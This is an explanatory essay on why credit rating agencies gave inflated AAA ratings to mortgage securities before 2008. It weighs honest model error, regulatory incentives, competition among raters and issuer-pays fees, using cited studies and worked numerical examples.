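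A 5% risk of a meltdown is still far too high for a AAA rating. If an analyst had given a 5% probability to the 2.3% loss that AAA RMBS eventually suffered, and expected no loss otherwise, the expected loss on a $1 million bond would have been $1,150, against Moody's limit of $16. The comparison is loose, partly because Lehman's analysts may have pictured smaller losses in a meltdown. But at 5% odds, even a 0.032% loss in the meltdown would have reached that limit. Optimism like Lehman's can explain why a bank kept buying these bonds, but to justify AAA on the tranches at risk, an agency had to be much more optimistic or leave out the worst scenario.

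Foote and colleagues also point out that the firms closest to the mortgage business lost heavily, which suggests that the banks believed in what they were selling. This is weaker evidence of what the agencies believed, because they did not have to own the bonds they rated. The banks' confidence may also have come partly from the ratings, and if so, it isn't separate evidence that the agencies were sincere.

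### Different models with a common mistake

The agencies did not all rate CDOs in the same way. Coval and colleagues list a CDO rating tool from each of the three agencies, all based on a "copula", a formula that makes defaults occur together by linking each one to correlated random numbers. But Griffin and colleagues say that S&P used this method while Moody's used binomial expansion, which replaces a real pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that default independently. Both accounts could be right if Moody's used different tools for different deals. The agencies also used different inputs, and their estimates of default correlation differed by more than half on average.

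Agencies can disagree widely and still make the same mistake. Suppose one agency assumes a correlation of 0.05 for the two bonds and another assumes twice that, 0.10. They put the senior tranche's chance of default at 1.45% and 1.9%. If house prices then fall everywhere and the correlation turns out to be 0.6, the correct figure is 6.4%, far above both estimates. The agencies' shared mistake was probably more basic than a formula. They did not seriously consider that house prices might fall steeply across the whole country.

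This version of the shared-error view is consistent with the evidence that the agencies used different models, but it explains less. It explains why the ratings were all too generous, but not why the grades that Moody's and S&P published matched almost perfectly. The evidence that the two agencies adjusted their results towards each other explains that match better.

### Why the error lasted

An agency that makes an honest mistake may still have reasons not to look for it. The bank complains at once if an assumption is too strict, because it has to provide a larger cushion against losses, but it has no reason to mention one that is too lenient. Investors find out about the lenient assumption only when loans default.

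Suppose an agency has made 100 mistakes in its assumptions, half too strict and half too lenient. Banks challenge 45 of the strict ones, which the agency investigates and corrects, but nobody challenges the lenient ones. Five strict mistakes and 50 lenient ones remain, so 91% of the remaining errors favour the banks, even though every correction was justified and nobody lied. Competing agencies that learned from the same clients would all come to err towards leniency, even if their original mistakes had nothing in common. There is no count of real complaints to test this against, but the example shows that honest error and commercial pressure are not always separate explanations.

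Griffin and colleagues point out that each agency could also have seen from its rival's published assumptions how uncertain the correlation estimates were. Coval and colleagues recommend that raters build such uncertainty into their calculations, and acknowledge that far fewer securities would then qualify as AAA. That would have been expensive for an agency. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured securities and 32% from corporate bonds, its traditional business. If it had made the change alone, banks could have taken their deals to other agencies.

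Investors who bet against the market were in the opposite position, because they stood to gain more from being right if few others agreed with them. Foote and colleagues note that two of the biggest winners of the crisis, the fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, had little or no previous experience of mortgage investments. Their success doesn't prove that any careful analyst would have seen the crash coming, since people who bet on crashes that never happen attract little attention. Foote and colleagues add that at the height of the boom, economic theory gave no clear prediction of where house prices would go. But to refuse a AAA rating, an agency only had to judge that a crash was too likely for that rating, not predict one.

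Buyers of the bonds could have made up for the agencies' error by demanding more interest on the weaker deals. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found preliminary evidence that buyers relied on the ratings instead. The prices of subprime RMBS followed the ratings closely, even after allowing for what was known about the loans and the securities. The part of the ratings that this information didn't explain was much less useful for predicting defaults, so buyers seem to have given the agencies' opinions too much weight.

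## The view that regulation and investors rewarded high ratings

In the explanations so far, investors paid more for AAA bonds because they believed the bonds were safe. Many investors also wanted the grade because regulation let them hold less capital against AAA bonds, or barred them from buying bonds with low grades, whatever they thought of the risk. On this view, the agencies gave matching high ratings partly because investors wanted high ratings.

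### What a AAA grade was worth to a bank

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. From 2002, American regulators generally required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk. They counted a AAA tranche at 20% of its value and a BBB tranche at 100%, so a bank needed $1.6 million of capital for $100 million of AAA tranches and $8 million for the same amount of BBB.

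Suppose a bank is considering a $100 million bond on which it privately expects to lose $200,000 a year. Shareholders' money costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. The table compares the bank's yearly position if the bond is rated BBB or AAA.

| | BBB rating | AAA rating |
|---|---|---|
| Interest above the bank's borrowing cost | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected losses | $200,000 | $200,000 |
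| Extra cost of the required capital | $800,000 | $160,000 |
| Left for the bank | $0 | $240,000 |

The bank knows the risk in both cases, but it is still $240,000 a year better off with the AAA rating, despite receiving less interest. The seller saves $400,000, so both sides gain from an inflated rating. The risk passes to the bank's creditors and its deposit insurer. A 2% loss on the bond is $2 million, which is more than all the capital held against the AAA version but only a quarter of the capital held against the BBB version.

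*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) points out that ratings also affected how much capital insurers and securities dealers needed. It describes a further step that cut a bank's requirement to zero. In July 2004, regulators exempted banks and savings institutions from an accounting rule that had kept most securitized assets on their books. A bank could then place such assets in a conduit, a separate shell company that paid for them with short-term borrowing. The bank usually promised to provide cash if the conduit could no longer borrow, so it kept the risk without holding capital against it. The type of short-term debt that conduits issued grew from about $600 billion in July 2004 to $1.2 trillion by the summer of 2007. The timing suggests that the exemption contributed to this growth, though the housing boom would have increased the borrowing anyway.

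### Ratings as licences

Other rules prohibited purchases, such as one White quotes that barred state savings associations from holding corporate bonds rated below investment grade. According to White, through rules like this, starting with the 1936 ban for banks, regulators delegated their judgement about safety to private firms and gave ratings the force of law. Investors not bound by these rules then had to follow ratings too. A hedge fund may think a downgrade is mistaken, but if the downgrade obliges banks and insurers to sell, the price will probably fall anyway.

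Private contracts had a similar effect. Pension fund trustees can't check every purchase, so they tell the fund's manager to buy only bonds above a certain grade. Only about 1% of corporate bonds were AAA, so a manager who needed top grades had little to buy until securitization produced far more AAA bonds, often paying higher interest. In a 2012 presentation with White, Abrantes-Metz argued that clients need some outside measure to restrain the people who invest their money. If so, clients would keep using ratings even if regulators stopped.

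Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, argued that the agencies had come to sell regulatory licences more than information. A bond seller needs a rating as a builder needs a permit, because regulations bar many investors from buying unrated bonds. The permit is just as useful to the builder if the inspector hardly looked at the building. An agency that sells licences can therefore stay profitable despite poor ratings, as long as regulators keep recognizing them.

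Dittrich (2007), in *The Credit Rating Industry*, treats "information value" and "license value" as alternative explanations of why people want ratings. The two are hard to separate using bond prices. Prices move when an agency changes a rating, but this could be because investors have learned something about the borrower or because the bond's legal status has changed and some investors can no longer hold it. White says conclusive evidence is hard to find.

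The licences can't explain the failure of 2008 by themselves, because they also covered corporate and municipal bonds. Abrantes-Metz observed that corporate ratings did about as well in the crisis as in a typical recession, and that municipal ratings did quite well. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) divided reformers into those who blame issuer-pays and those who blame the licences for keeping out competitors and giving the agencies a near-monopoly. After reviewing the research on how ratings became inflated, he sided with those who blame issuer-pays.

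### When rules discourage careful rating

Opp, Opp and Harris try to explain in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* why rating standards vary over time and between types of asset. In their model, a bond's rating informs investors and also determines how regulators treat the institutions that hold the bond. When regulation favours high ratings, an agency can therefore sell favourable regulatory treatment as well as information.

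A simplified example shows how this can change an agency's behaviour. Suppose banks bring an agency 100 deals, of which 40 are bad. Each bad deal is worth $6 million less than it costs. If the agency examines the deals, it can refuse a high rating to the bad ones and save investors $240 million. Investors will pay more for bonds that have passed such a check, and the agency can collect the gain through its fees. But whenever it refuses a high rating, it also gives up what the buyer would have paid for the regulatory benefit. Examining the deals is profitable only if

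bad deals refused × (loss avoided − regulatory benefit) > cost of examining all the deals.

Simple bonds cost $50 million to examine in this example, and complex ones cost $150 million.

| Regulatory benefit per deal | Gain from refusing 40 bad deals | Simple bonds | Complex bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $240 million | examines | examines |
| $2 million | $160 million | examines | examines |
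| $4 million | $80 million | examines | rates everything highly |
| $5 million | $40 million | rates everything highly | rates everything highly |

When the benefit is $4 million, the agency still checks simple bonds but no longer checks complex ones. The same rule could therefore leave corporate ratings mostly reliable while making CDO ratings unreliable. There is some evidence that buyers distrusted complexity. In a study by He and colleagues, mortgage deals with twice as many tranches paid a spread about 10% higher on their AAA tranches. The spread is the interest above a benchmark rate. This result fits the explanation above, but it also fits the theory that sellers of complex securities gained more from shopping for ratings.

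Opp and colleagues found that regulation favouring high ratings can make ratings more or less informative, though it always increases the volume of highly rated securities. An agency that examines deals carelessly will refuse some good ones and approve some bad ones. Suppose better analysis would lead it to approve 12 more good deals and refuse 8 more bad ones. Each $1 million of regulatory benefit per highly rated deal then adds $12 million to what the agency gains from approving the good deals and takes $8 million from what it gains by refusing the bad ones. In this case, a moderate benefit gives the agency more reason to be careful, but once the benefit is large enough, the agency can earn more by approving everything.

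Harris, Opp and Opp (2010) call an earlier version of the model a "rational expectations framework", meaning that investors correctly anticipate how the agency will behave. Investors may pay for a high rating while knowing that it contains little information, so the model does not require anyone to be fooled.

### Managers who invest other people's money

The economist Charles Calomiris argued that institutional investors wanted inflated ratings. He said they encouraged the agencies to build models that ignored or underestimated important risks, because the people choosing the bonds had different interests from the people whose money they invested.

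Suppose a pension fund lets its manager buy only AAA bonds. One pays 5% a year. Another pays 5.3%, but each year it has a 2% chance of losing 30% of its value. The second bond earns the fund an extra 0.3 percentage points in interest but loses an average of 0.6 points a year to defaults, so the fund should prefer the first. But a manager who buys the second bond will earn more than a cautious colleague in 49 years out of 50, and has a 90% chance of doing so for five years in a row. If the bond then fails, the manager can point to its AAA rating and to all the other funds that bought it. An accurate rating would protect the pensioners by keeping the bond out of the fund, but the manager would lose a profitable purchase.

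Calomiris's main evidence is that the worst rating errors were predictable, which makes it harder to excuse them as innocent mistakes by firms rating new products. The finding that a simple model could improve on the agencies' mortgage ratings supports him. But predictability doesn't show who wanted the errors, because an agency trying to please sellers would also have made them, as would one that had neglected to update its model.

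He also distinguished inflated ratings from uninformative ones. If an agency gives AA to every bond that deserves BBB, investors who know this can correct for it and lose nothing. Inflation is a bigger problem for regulators, because capital rules use the published grade. A bank would hold too little capital even if everyone in the market understood what the grade meant.

### Whether investors were deceived

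If buyers wanted high grades but were not deceived by them, they should have demanded more interest on the AAA bonds with the most inflated ratings. A study by He and colleagues tested this on RMBS issued between 2000 and 2006 without backing from the government-sponsored mortgage agencies. They expected the rating agencies to favour large issuers, because those issuers brought them the most business. The ten largest issuers accounted for between 55% and 68% of new deals each year.

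In boom years, buyers did demand higher interest from large issuers than from small ones. Jie He and colleagues estimated that in 2006, a AAA tranche from an issuer with a tenth of the market paid a spread about 13% higher than one from a very small issuer, after adjusting for other differences in the loans and issuers. That added about 0.19 percentage points of interest a year. The gap was about 10% for lower-rated tranches. In quieter years, there was no significant difference.

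The buyers' suspicions were justified. By April 2009, prices of AAA tranches sold during the boom had fallen about 10 percentage points further for large issuers than for small ones, and the difference was about 11 points among lower-rated tranches. The result for AAA prices is less secure than the one for interest, because it disappeared when He and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between issuers. They also had price histories for only 9,299 tranches, mostly from larger deals, compared with initial spreads for more than 65,000.

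The extra interest was small compared with the later fall in price. The average tranche in the study had an expected life of 5.6 years, so an extra 0.19 percentage points a year comes to about $1.06 on a $100 bond, while the extra fall in price was about $10. He and colleagues found that the initial spread explained only a little of the difference in later AAA prices and none of the difference among lower-rated tranches.

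Buyers may still have understood the ratings. If they thought a crash had a one-in-ten chance, $1.06 was a fair price for the risk of losing $10 more. The gap could mean that they underestimated how much the agencies favoured large issuers, or that they understood the favouritism but were too optimistic about house prices. Either way, they had noticed a difference between bonds with the same rating.

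The 2016 study by He and colleagues showed that, outside the AAA tranches, initial interest predicted losses only on securities with a single rating. Ratings explained less about losses on those securities than on securities with several ratings, so buyers may have done more of their own analysis when only one agency had rated a bond. The 2011 study also suggests that agreement between agencies reassured buyers, since lower-rated tranches on which the agencies had published different grades paid spreads about 10% higher than tranches on which they agreed.

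Investors also paid extra for CDOs with two ratings, even though the second rating gave them no protection. This is compatible with the evidence that investors were suspicious if they were not all alike. A fund whose mandate requires two ratings needs the second one before it can buy, even if that rating contains no information. A trusting buyer may pay for the same rating as confirmation. A sceptical buyer with no mandate can demand more interest or stay away. Bond prices combine all these views. If buyers with half the money had demanded an extra 0.38 points from large issuers and the rest had demanded nothing, the market might have settled near the 0.19 points that He and colleagues found. What looks like partial awareness across the market could therefore be an average of buyers who were fully aware and buyers who were not aware at all.

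Whether investors were deceived also depends on who counts as an investor. White notes that financial institutions, not retail customers, suffered the losses on the misrated mortgage securities. But an institution's losses eventually reach its shareholders, its pensioners or the taxpayers who rescue it. A manager could have known that a AAA rating was too high while the people whose money was at stake trusted it.

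Banks kept the top tranches of their own CDOs, but this is not clear evidence that they trusted the ratings. They may have believed the tranches were safe, but the capital rules also let them hold the tranches with little capital.

### Why better ratings might find no buyers

If buyers profit from the rating itself, adding agencies or making them more accurate may change little. In the earlier example, an honest agency would tell the bank that its AAA bond deserves BBB. The bank has no reason to pay for that opinion, because it would lose its $240,000 a year if regulators accepted it. A new competitor would mainly give the bank another place to look for a AAA rating. Changing who pays the agency would not help much either, because this bank would want the AAA rating whether it or the seller paid.

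To make buyers value accuracy, regulators would have to change what buyers gain from a high rating. White wants regulators to stop relying on ratings, as the United States later did in many of its rules, and to make each institution justify its choice of bonds and advisers. But a bank that judges its own bonds can still hold less capital by calling them safe. In Efing's (2013) model of bank regulation, by contrast, society gains most if regulators keep capital rules tied to ratings and discipline the agencies. That requires regulators to recognize inflated ratings before the bonds fail, which they failed to do before 2008.

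These objections apply only to buyers who gain from a high rating. An investor who bears their own losses and isn't bound by capital rules or an investment mandate would still have good reason to pay for an accurate rating.

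## Whether more competition makes ratings worse

When Congress opened the rating business to newcomers in 2006, it followed a view many users of ratings held. Paul Schott Stevens, president of the trade association for American investment funds, told the Senate that robust competition was the best way to keep ratings reliable. Raymond McDaniel of Moody's had told the SEC the opposite. He had an obvious interest in keeping competitors out, but he could still have been right. He said new agencies had historically attracted clients by offering higher ratings, so more of them would make ratings less useful to investors.

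Competition may improve ratings because rivals can expose a careless agency, and investors who lose faith in an agency can punish it only if they have another to turn to. But competition may also make ratings worse, because it reduces the future profits that make honesty worthwhile and gives dissatisfied clients somewhere else to go.

Deciding between these predictions requires distinguishing strict ratings from accurate ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) predicts that corporate ratings become stricter when the big agencies have more market power, because investors don't punish optimistic and pessimistic bias equally. If they punish optimism more, a dominant agency may be too harsh, and competition could make its ratings both more generous and more accurate. Judging whether competition made ratings worse therefore requires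 evidence on how well they predicted default, as well as on whether they rose.

### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

The best-known test is *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), which studied ratings of companies and their bonds, not mortgage securities. Moody's and S&P had long dominated that market. Fitch was much smaller until it merged with another agency, IBCA, in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

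Investors came to treat Fitch as an equal. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings to decide whether a bond belonged in its investment-grade index. It then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. A bond with BBB- from S&P and the equivalent of BB+ from Moody's had counted as junk, but after the change a BBB- from Fitch would make it investment grade.

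Fitch's market share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share of ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, road and pipeline transport. If competition lowers standards, Moody's and S&P should have relaxed theirs more for property companies than for transport companies over those years. Becker and Milbourn made this comparison across all industries. It controls for lasting differences between industries and for anything that affected them all in the same year, such as a recession.

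They found that the established agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-notch rise for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when they followed the same companies over time and allowed for changes in the companies' accounts. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating.

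The ratings also became less informative. Investors normally demand less interest on highly rated bonds, but this relationship was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was 31% (the 75th percentile) than where it was 13% (the 25th percentile). Investors seem to have put less weight on ratings issued under stronger competition.

In one specification, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

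Becker and Milbourn's coefficients imply that, as Fitch's share went from low to high, the default rate fell from about 2.4% to 1.0% among weaker companies and rose from about 0.3% to 0.5% among investment-grade companies. Much of the change in the ratio between these rates therefore came from fewer defaults among companies that S&P had rated as risky. That specification also did not adjust for the year. Fitch's share was smallest in the late 1990s, and the ratings of those years preceded a wave of corporate bankruptcies, so the timing of the recession could account for part of the difference.

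After the researchers adjusted for year, industry and company accounts, the difference in default risk between one rating and the next still shrank by almost two thirds. But they could match only 186 defaults to earlier accounts, 40 of them by investment-grade companies. When they averaged the data within each industry and year, the decline was only 14%. It is fairly safe to say that S&P's ratings predicted default less well where Fitch was strong, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

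### Whether Fitch caused the change

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so whatever attracted it to an industry could also have raised the other agencies' ratings there. Becker and Milbourn considered several such explanations. They found almost no sign that Fitch's share followed growth in debt or profits, as it should have if Fitch had expanded in booming industries. Company accounts also predicted default about as well where Fitch had expanded as elsewhere, which suggests that it had not moved into industries where default was hard to predict.

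Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation here. Moody's and S&P rated almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay. A company could add a Fitch rating, but it couldn't avoid the other two. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower Moody's and S&P ratings than similar bonds, so Fitch wasn't simply rating the companies that its rivals rated highly.

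Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its 1995 share alone, assuming that every industry moved steadily towards the same level of about 35% by 2006. An industry that started at 5% would reach about 19% in 2000, and one that started at 25% would reach about 30%. These predictions can't reflect anything that happened after 1995. When the researchers used them in place of the actual shares, the estimated effect on ratings was larger, though not statistically significant in one of four versions. They advised against relying on the exact size of this estimate.

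This method still assumes that ratings had no other reason to rise faster in industries where Fitch had started small. If construction companies became safer in ways their accounts didn't show, for example, S&P would have had good reason to raise their ratings. If Fitch was also growing faster in construction because it had started small there, its growth would look like the cause of the higher ratings.

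Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but controlled for industry effects that researchers can't observe directly. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not lead to rating inflation.

That seriously challenges the claim that Fitch pushed ratings up. It is a weaker answer to the evidence on default, because ratings can become less informative without rising on average. An agency that spent less on analysis would give more ratings that were too high and more that were too low. The two studies leave the effect on corporate ratings uncertain, and neither suggests that a third large agency would make the other two more careful.

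Becker and Milbourn also warned against applying their results directly to the crisis. Fitch was already a substantial rater of structured securities before their period began, so there was no comparable entry into that market. Fitch rated a smaller share of new RMBS in 2007 than in 2000. A growing number of competitors therefore can't explain why mortgage ratings became so much worse in those years, although the existing competition may still have done harm.

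### Thinner cushions in commercial mortgage deals

The nearest pre-crisis evidence comes from bonds backed by loans on offices, shops and other commercial property. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, studied deals from 2002 to 2007. They measured Fitch's share of the whole market and estimated how likely the bank was to hire Fitch for each deal. Loss cushions were thinner where either figure was higher, even after adjusting for deal characteristics.

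Thinner cushions could mean that the agencies had relaxed their standards, but they could also result from how banks chose among honest agencies. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation* models this choice as an auction. Each agency tells the bank how large a cushion it would require for AAA. The bank then chooses which agencies to pay and builds the deal to satisfy the strictest of those it chose.

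Suppose the right cushion is 20%, and honest agencies' estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A bank that needs two ratings hires the two most lenient agencies and provides the larger of the two cushions they require. With two agencies in the market, it has to hire both, and the average cushion is 21.1%. With three agencies it is 20%, with four it is 19.4%, and with six it is 18.7%.

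In this example, adding a third agency makes the cushions thinner, but they had been thicker than necessary. Adding more agencies makes them too thin, even though every agency is honest. Cohen and Manuszak's finding therefore shows that investors had less protection when agencies competed more, but not how much of the lost protection they had needed.

### S&P's stricter entry into insurance ratings

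The best case for competition comes from ratings of insurance companies, which measure an insurer's ability to pay claims. For decades, A.M. Best had almost no competition in this business. S&P entered in the late 1980s, and the number of American property and liability insurers it fully rated grew from 25 in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

*Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that S&P held insurers to a higher standard than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. The paper used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, then compared insurers that the two agencies had given similar grades. Because insurers chose whether to get an S&P rating, a difference in risk between the two groups could also have come from which insurers applied. The paper used a statistical correction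 to separate this self-selection from the difference in standards, and found that S&P was stricter and that the insurers that went to it were also better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

According to Doherty and colleagues, a company may pay for a rating from a stricter agency because each grade covers a wide range of risk. Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer whose chance of insolvency is between 0.1% and 0.9%, and that insurers are spread evenly across this range. Customers who see only the A will assume a risk of 0.5%. An insurer whose actual risk is 0.2% loses by being grouped with weaker companies.

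If S&P gives an A only to insurers with a risk below 0.5%, customers will assume that a company with an A from both S&P and A.M. Best has a risk of about 0.3%. That company can charge more for its policies, so it has a reason to pay S&P. If S&P instead gave an A to every insurer with a risk below 1.3%, customers would learn nothing new from it about a company that A.M. Best had already rated A, and that company would have little reason to pay for the second rating.

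A weaker insurer would still have liked an A from a lenient agency, but the rating would have been worth paying for only if customers didn't notice the agency's lower standards. Many important customers were hard to fool. Companies buying insurance for their own operations usually required a strong insurer, and brokers often refused to recommend one that A.M. Best had rated below A-. Buyers of car and home insurance paid less attention, partly because state guarantee funds protected them.

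Doherty and colleagues also found that A.M. Best responded to S&P's arrival by disclosing more information. In this case, both agencies added information, as supporters of competition had predicted.

The theory leaves out the danger that an agency will privately give a favoured client a better grade than its scale allows. In the model, an agency can decide how much to reveal, but it chooses its grading scale in advance, learns each company's true quality and then applies the scale as announced. The model therefore explains why a newcomer might choose a strict scale, but not what would make it keep to that scale when a large client threatened to leave.

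### New raters after the crisis

Mortgage bonds provided another test after 2008, when smaller agencies won a large part of the business. Investors who had lost money on AAA bonds had good reason to want a stricter rater. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) examined the newcomers' ratings of structured securities when the established agencies had a very poor reputation and fewer fees were at stake.

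The newcomers issued higher ratings than the established agencies. The gap was largest for interest-only tranches, which receive part of the interest on the loans but no principal. Flynn and Ghent also found what they called suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous in products where the newcomers gained market share.

Investors' complaints fit this account. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017), money managers said the smaller agencies DBRS and Kroll were too generous when they took business from the big three around 2013 and 2014. Moody's had demanded more protection for the riskiest commercial mortgage bonds, and banks responded by hiring agencies with easier requirements. National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis* reports that Kroll later paid $2 million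 to settle SEC charges that it had not followed its rating standards for commercial mortgage bonds and for securities backed by corporate loans. Another agency, Morningstar, paid a larger penalty.

Higher ratings from a newcomer aren't necessarily wrong. The established agencies may have become too cautious after their failure, and a new agency with no reputation to repair could have been more accurate. Finding out which ratings were more accurate would require comparing them with later losses.

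*Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022), a European Central Bank working paper, examines the same question for RMBS. It covers 4,190 tranches sold in Europe and the United States between 2017 and the third quarter of 2020. DBRS and Kroll together supplied around 60% of the US ratings in its data. The table compares the grades DBRS or Kroll gave with those an older agency gave the same tranches.

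| Agencies compared | Tranches | Same grade | Newer rater higher | Newer rater lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRS and Moody's | 721 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| DBRS and S&P | 502 | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Kroll and Moody's | 582 | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Kroll and S&P | 230 | 60% | 35% | 5% |

When the agencies disagreed, the newer rater usually gave the higher rating, most often by one notch. Rating shopping may explain part of this difference, since banks chose which agencies to hire.

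The evidence on how the agencies reacted to each other is mixed. As Moody's market share grew, Kroll's ratings became more generous than Moody's on the tranches they shared, while DBRS's became stricter relative to Moody's. Van Breemen and colleagues also estimated how each agency's own standards changed. DBRS's ratings were almost a notch higher when Moody's share was one standard deviation larger. S&P's were about two notches higher when DBRS or Kroll had a larger share, but this didn't hold clearly for tranches that S&P shared with either of them. Moody's became stricter as Kroll grew.

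The sizes of these estimates deserve little weight. The data contain only eight values for each agency's market share, one for Europe and one for the United States in each of four years, and Kroll had no European business until 2020. One estimate implies that Moody's ratings fell by 8.6 notches when Kroll's share rose by one standard deviation, which isn't believable as an effect of competition. The paper's conclusion also describes S&P as stricter on tranches that the newer agencies had not rated, although the paper's estimates suggest S&P was more lenient on them.

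A simpler and more informative comparison in the same paper shows that the newer agencies were more likely to give a higher rating than their larger competitor if the deal came from a large issuer. This pattern was clearest for Kroll, and it is consistent with the favouritism towards large issuers that He and colleagues inferred from bond prices before 2008. But van Breemen and colleagues did not follow the tranches to see which ratings were right, so large issuers may also have had strengths that the adjustments missed.

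Other studies they summarize also disagree. One found that DBRS's ratings of Canadian corporate bonds became more favourable and less informative when S&P had a larger market share. Another, on securitized debt, found no sign that agencies biased their ratings to gain business.

### When a new rater gains by being strict

A strict new agency can survive more easily when clients add its rating to an existing one than when they replace the existing one. Almost 95% of insurers still had an A.M. Best rating in 2000, so S&P was mostly selling a second rating to companies that already had a public one. A bank selling mortgage bonds, by contrast, could replace a strict agency with a lenient one.

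This choice depends partly on how much outsiders can learn about the asset. Moody's and S&P could rate a company's bonds without its permission because the company published accounts. Becker and Milbourn point out that the seller of a structured security could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information. Public data also let Doherty and colleagues check how strict each insurance rating was. Investors in a CDO had no such simple check, so it would have been harder for an agency to prove that its AAA meant more than a competitor's.

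Competition also disciplines a careless agency sooner if its mistakes show quickly. Suppose bonds with a certain grade should default 1% of the time within three years, but a careless agency gives the grade to bonds that default 2% of the time. If it rates 100 such bonds and the defaults are independent, there is a 40% chance that no more than one will default. Its record would look no worse than the average for correctly graded bonds. With 1,000 bonds, the chance of ten or fewer defaults is about 1%.

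Mortgage bonds didn't default independently, so even thousands of them could look safe until house prices fell. Corporate bonds may take ten or twenty years to mature. Becker and Milbourn contrast them with share analysts' short-term forecasts, which investors can check much sooner. They cite evidence that competition among analysts had good effects. Faster checking may not be the only reason, because investors also pay for the analysts' work indirectly.

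Even if an agency could prove it was strict, investors would need to reward the bank for hiring it. Suppose a $500 million mortgage deal needs a 20% cushion to get AAA from a lenient agency and 25% from a strict one. Choosing the strict agency shrinks the AAA tranche from $400 million to $375 million. If the bank has to pay one percentage point more interest on the $25 million it moves to a lower tranche, the stricter rating costs it $250,000 a year. The bank will choose the strict agency only if investors accept at least 0.07 percentage points less interest on the remaining AAA bonds.

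Investors who care about losses might give up that much, but it is more than the 0.04 to 0.05 points they gave up before the crisis for AAA tranches with a second rating. Buyers who want AAA only to satisfy a capital rule will give up nothing.

We can't tell from these studies which of these conditions matters most, because several of them differ between markets at once. The number of agencies also differs, since S&P's arrival in insurance took that market from one main rater to two, while Fitch's growth in corporate bonds took that market from two to three. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, which would fit both cases. Insurers paid for S&P's stricter ratings, so being paid by the companies it rates doesn't always make a new competitor more lenient.

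## Whether it matters who pays the rater

Issuer-pays was decades old by 2008, so it can't explain the timing of the failure on its own. It could still make ratings higher, or less accurate, than they would be if investors paid. Testing this requires comparing agencies that rate the same bonds but charge different parties. The 1970s allow one such comparison, because Moody's and S&P switched to issuer-pays at different times.

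### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, but investors paid for S&P's corporate ratings until the middle of 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

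Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations. If companies had become safer in 1974, both agencies should have raised their ratings, and the gap would have stayed the same. Instead, the gap closed, but only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. It would also have closed if Moody's had become stricter, but it is hard to see why Moody's would have done so on just those bonds.

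The effect was modest. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the increase lowered the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, because a company that pays an agency may also show it plans and forecasts that outsiders never see. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined both agencies' switches to issuer payment and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. Companies that issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about also tended to earn higher profits later. On this reading, S&P's ratings were too harsh before 1974 because it had too little information.

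The finding about fees could reflect pressure on the agencies to give high ratings, better information from companies, or both, since a company with a lot to gain from a higher rating also has good reason to share favourable news. The benefit of shared information was probably smaller for mortgage securities, because banks already gave the agencies files on every loan. The pressure was probably greater, because a few banks brought most of the deals.

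### Ratings that investors paid for

In more recent decades, a few small agencies have sold ratings to subscribers. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared one of them, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to identify companies at risk of default. They still lagged after the researchers allowed for Moody's practice of avoiding frequent changes.

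Rapid Ratings also ranked companies more accurately by risk. This measure depends only on the order in which an agency ranks companies, so an agency can't do better on it just by grading every company more strictly. For example, if 20 out of 1,000 companies default, an agency that had placed 16 of them among its 100 lowest-rated companies ranked them better than one that had placed 12 there.

Part of the difference may come from regulation rather than from who paid. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, note that Moody's was more generous than a subscription agency mainly on bonds just inside investment grade, which many regulated investors could not have bought if they had been rated lower.

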